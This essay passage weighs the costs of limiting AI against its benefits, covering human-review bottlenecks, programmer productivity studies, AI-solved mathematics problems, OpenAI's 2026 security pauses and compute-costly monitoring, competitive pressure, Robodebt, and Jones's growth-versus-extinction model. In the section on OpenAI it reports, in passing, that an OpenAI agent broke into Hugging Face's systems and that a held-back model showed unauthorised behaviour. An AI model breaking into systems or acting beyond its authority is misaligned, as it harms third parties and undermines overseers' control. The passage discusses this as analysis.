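Human review can slow work much closer to home. By Amdahl's law, which Branwen used to argue that agents will outcompete tools, a job in which people still do a share *s* and AI does the rest *k* times as fast becomes

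1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is human review. If AI does the other nine hours' work nine times as fast, the job takes two hours, so output is five times as high. If AI then becomes ten times faster still, output rises to only about nine times the original. No improvement in the AI can take it beyond ten.

The limit of ten applies to each hour of review, not to the whole organisation. A company that wants twenty times the output can pay for more reviewers if it can find people who know the work. The break-even condition for review then shows when the expense is worthwhile.

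In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same idea to a model of a whole economy in which machines take over more and more tasks. They argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth, even if machines become extremely good at everything else. Charles Jones has since called such tasks "weak links". By the formula above, if AI did 2% of the economy's work instantly and at no cost, total output would rise by only about 2%.

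How tightly the bottleneck binds depends on how easily AI can replace human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, plenty of one input cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard model, if human effort stays the same and AI's contribution grows *k* times, output becomes

[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*ᵖ]^(−1/*p*)

times as high, where *p* = 1/σ − 1 and *s* is the weight of human effort. If σ is 0.5, then *p* is 1 and this is the same as the formula for the ten-hour job. If σ is 0.25, *p* is 3, and with a human weight of one tenth, even unlimited AI could only raise output to about 2.2 times its original level. A recent estimate for software is 0.25.

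### What programmers produced

The best measurements come from software development, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised trials involving 4,867 developers. Those given an assistant that suggested lines of code completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could easily have been 13% or 39%.

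Later tools did much more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

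MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues, who estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. In four large app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not rise.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company whose chief technology officer ordered it in June 2025 to double its output with AI within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

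The company reached its target in the tenth month. The order made little immediate difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level under the strictest comparison. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The increase also didn't come mainly from splitting work into smaller pieces, since the additional pull requests were larger. However, the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code, and developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

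Much of the strain fell on code reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers later reversed or fixed merged changes at about the same rates as before.

This is good evidence for the objection from progress. The company let human review decline, doubled its output and saw no increase in the errors it measured. He and colleagues point out that the company is an unusually favourable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Reversals also reveal only the mistakes that somebody notices, and two years of records may not show whether people can still understand and change the code later. The managers also could not tell from the count of merged pull requests that people were reading less of the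 code.

### Review, demand or quality?

If review were the only thing holding back releases, companies could get most of the missing output by relaxing it. Commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level, but releases rose to only 1.3 times. Under the simple bottleneck formula, bottlenecks could explain the whole difference only if people accounted for about 64% of the work behind a release. That share seems too high for review alone, though it might be right for all the human work involved, including deciding what to build, talking to customers and testing the product.

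Review is part of the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers blamed AI for larger and more numerous pull requests, poorer quality and authors who took too little care with their submissions. They said this led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. They also said AI reviewers helped with speed and quality, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has dealt with the problem by instructing its agents that people must not review the code.

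Part of the burden falls on people who gain nothing from the extra output. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and anyone can send them a change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests and said that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers added to the pressure. A newcomer can now produce in minutes a submission that takes a maintainer an hour to check, so the project may have become less productive even though the newcomer has become more productive.

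In the app marketplaces, limited demand is a better explanation than slow review for why people use apps no more than before. Apps on sale have already passed whatever review their makers gave them, so slow review cannot be what limits their use. People have only so many hours a day, and a new budgeting app may take users from an old one. Quality could also matter, if many of the new apps are not worth using. Relaxing review would not increase demand and might make quality worse.

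None of these studies separates the three explanations. A company could do so by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers and seeing whether those teams released more software and whether customers used it. Until somebody tries this, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between 180% and 30% to human review.

### What AI has delivered in mathematics

In mathematics, checking can be much faster, and many open problems have recently been resolved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single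 year was four.

Many of these results were cheap. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly puts the computing cost of a typical result at between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had set its model about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success was about eleven times higher, or up to about $11,000. That is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

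A limit on authority need not have prevented any of this, because a model can write a proof without permission to act on anything outside its test environment. But limits on capability or pace might have delayed the proofs. For example, a strict cap on computing power such as Aguirre's might have kept the necessary models from existing.

How much that wait would have mattered depends on what people do with the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for the results OpenAI released in October. He has no doubt that some practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that someone might be happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. Human study would then be another bottleneck,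 and the objection from progress would apply to it too.

### What caution cost OpenAI

Security precautions slowed research at OpenAI, a leading developer, in 2026. After its agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research environments where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

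According to the same announcement, OpenAI watches its models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access with automated systems that use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. With a fixed supply of computers, a company that monitored everything at that rate could do about 17% less work, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule supports objection well because staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before stopping the activity.

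OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. By then the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

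It is hard to work out from these dates how much a pause harms the public. By Bostrom's count, about 2.4 million people die in two weeks, so a two-week pause in training would do very great harm if it postponed the end of most deaths by two weeks. But a pause at one company does not stop its rivals, and new treatments still need trials and factories. OpenAI was also short of computing power for reasons unrelated to safety. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of heavy demand. Computers left idle by a paused training run may therefore be useful for something else.

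Part of the cost also came from OpenAI's earlier lack of caution. It had relied on containment that failed, then had to rebuild its research systems in a hurry while work was on hold. Building the controls earlier would also have cost money, but might have caused fewer interruptions.

### The price of falling behind

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to less careful rivals. OpenAI allowed for this when it updated its safety framework in 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed and saying so publicly.

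Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long a developer can pause before losing its lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. If a leading company stopped for three months while everyone else continued, its customers might therefore be able to get a similar model without paying it for access. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days, more than a quarter of that three-month lead.

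This probably overstates the loss, because a pause in one kind of training does not delay a product by the same number of days. Makers of open-weight models also learn from the leaders, so they may slow down when the leaders do. But the lead over other closed developers can be much smaller than three months, and even a short delay may matter to a company competing with them.

The obvious remedy is for rivals to slow down together. According to Siddiqui, Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, though agreement with competitors could be difficult. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to slow some releases or offer them first to selected partners, and that the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" development. Neither company had stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI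 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Altman as saying that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum", but in the same interview he said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon.

Competition is a good reason to apply the same limits to every developer. A benefits office has no competitors, so competition is a poor reason for it to drop its own limits. It can buy the newest model on the day it comes out and still let a clerk make the decisions.

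### Errors, trust and skills

The bottleneck formula counts finished jobs, whether or not anyone did them correctly, so it can miss the cost of errors. In Robodebt, dropping individual investigations let the Australian department start cases about fifty times as fast, but the government later had to cancel the debts and pay compensation. This included A$475 million agreed in 2025, or nearly A$1,200 for each of the 400,000 people affected, on top of the earlier settlement. Requiring an official to establish people's real earnings would have slowed the scheme enormously but saved money overall.

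This comparison overstates the value of limits because any safeguard looks cheap next to a known disaster. For each case like Robodebt, there may be many systems where human checks found little, and unnecessary checks don't receive the scrutiny of a royal commission. The company that He and colleagues studied may have had one such system.

Limits might also pay for themselves by making people more willing to use AI. Waymo lost access to California's freeways after its cars entered a closed section of road, and it might have kept that market if it had set stricter limits itself. Casper and colleagues observed that doubts about reliability were holding back the adoption of agents. The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples. A researcher could test it by offering customers the same system with and without a right of appeal and comparing how many accept each version.

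Limits on AI can also preserve staff skills, a saving that rarely appears in a company's accounts. An organisation that lets its staff forget how to do the work may later be unable to check the AI, or to carry on when it fails. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who used AI while learning a new tool scored worse on a later test than those who didn't, and were not significantly faster, so practising without AI took little extra time. Shen told Scientific American that people should use AI to deepen cognitive effort rather than avoid it. Nobody has yet worked out what those skills are worth to an employer over several years.

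### Growth against catastrophe

Charles Jones has also modelled how much danger would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his 2024 paper, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner wants to maximise people's welfare, allowing for the chance that nobody survives.

In a simple version of the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. Initially, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6% (1% of six years' consumption), so the planner keeps the AI on. As people get richer, they value life more highly compared with additional consumption. When a year of life is worth ten times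 a year's consumption, the gain and the loss are equal and the planner switches the AI off.

The stopping date depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times as rich if they survive, but they have a 33% chance of dying. If additional consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of death of about 4%.

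Two people can agree on how fast AI would make the economy grow and how dangerous it is, and still disagree about whether to run it for five years or forty. Bostrom notes that if AI also prevents deaths, Jones's planner will tolerate much more risk, because longer life, unlike extra consumption, does not lose its value as people get richer.

Leo XIV's case for a slower pace needs a method of this kind for weighing caution against the harm of waiting. Neither model, however, includes the possibility that people lose the ability to refuse a decision while keeping their lives and incomes. A planner who valued that ability would stop sooner, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its value.

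### Which costs are measured?

| Cost or saving | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More work for reviewers | He and colleagues' records of one company | Measured |
| Releases held back by human work | Demirer and colleagues' data on 100,000 developers | Gap measured; its cause inferred |
| Automated monitoring | OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% | The company's estimate |
| Delays to training and releases | OpenAI's dates | Dates known; effect on the public unknown |
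| Ground lost to rivals | The lag of open-weight models | Lag estimated from benchmarks; loss from a delay inferred |
| Slower growth and later cures | Bostrom's and Jones's models | Modelled |
| Ordinary errors avoided | Compensation after failures such as Robodebt | Measured for a few failures; modelled for most limits |
| Catastrophe avoided | Bostrom's and Jones's models | Modelled |

The largest estimates of both costs and savings come from models, which are very sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check yet. An argument about a global pause will therefore depend mostly on those assumptions. An office deciding whether to review its software's decisions can get better evidence, because it can measure its own errors, delays and salaries.

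### Limits where errors are grave

An organisation can avoid much of the bottleneck by reviewing only the decisions that matter most. In the ten-hour job, AI cut nine hours of work to one, and the hour of review brought the total to two. If only one job in ten needs review, the average falls to 1.1 hours, and output rises to about nine times the original instead of five. If that tenth contains 80% of the grave errors, the organisation keeps most of the protection while using a tenth of the reviewers' time.

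It is hard to know which tenth to choose. A company that asks its AI to flag risky cases will miss those in which the AI is confidently wrong. The benefits office can use an easier rule, because it can see what a decision would do before it takes effect. Software could approve claims by itself, and a clerk could review every decision to refuse or stop a payment. A wrong approval costs the state some money, which it can sometimes recover, while a wrong refusal may leave a family without food. Most claimants would get their money sooner, and the clerk would have time to read the remaining files.

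This arrangement has its own costs. The software might approve more claims that it should refuse, so the office would need to check a random sample of approvals. The office also loses money on payments that continue during a review if the software was right to refuse the claim. Both costs are easy to measure, and the office bears them instead of the family, so its managers have a reason to finish reviews quickly. They would also have a reason to relabel decisions. If the rule covers only "refusals", the software may begin to "suspend" claims or leave them "pending", so the rule has to apply to anything that leaves a family without its payment.
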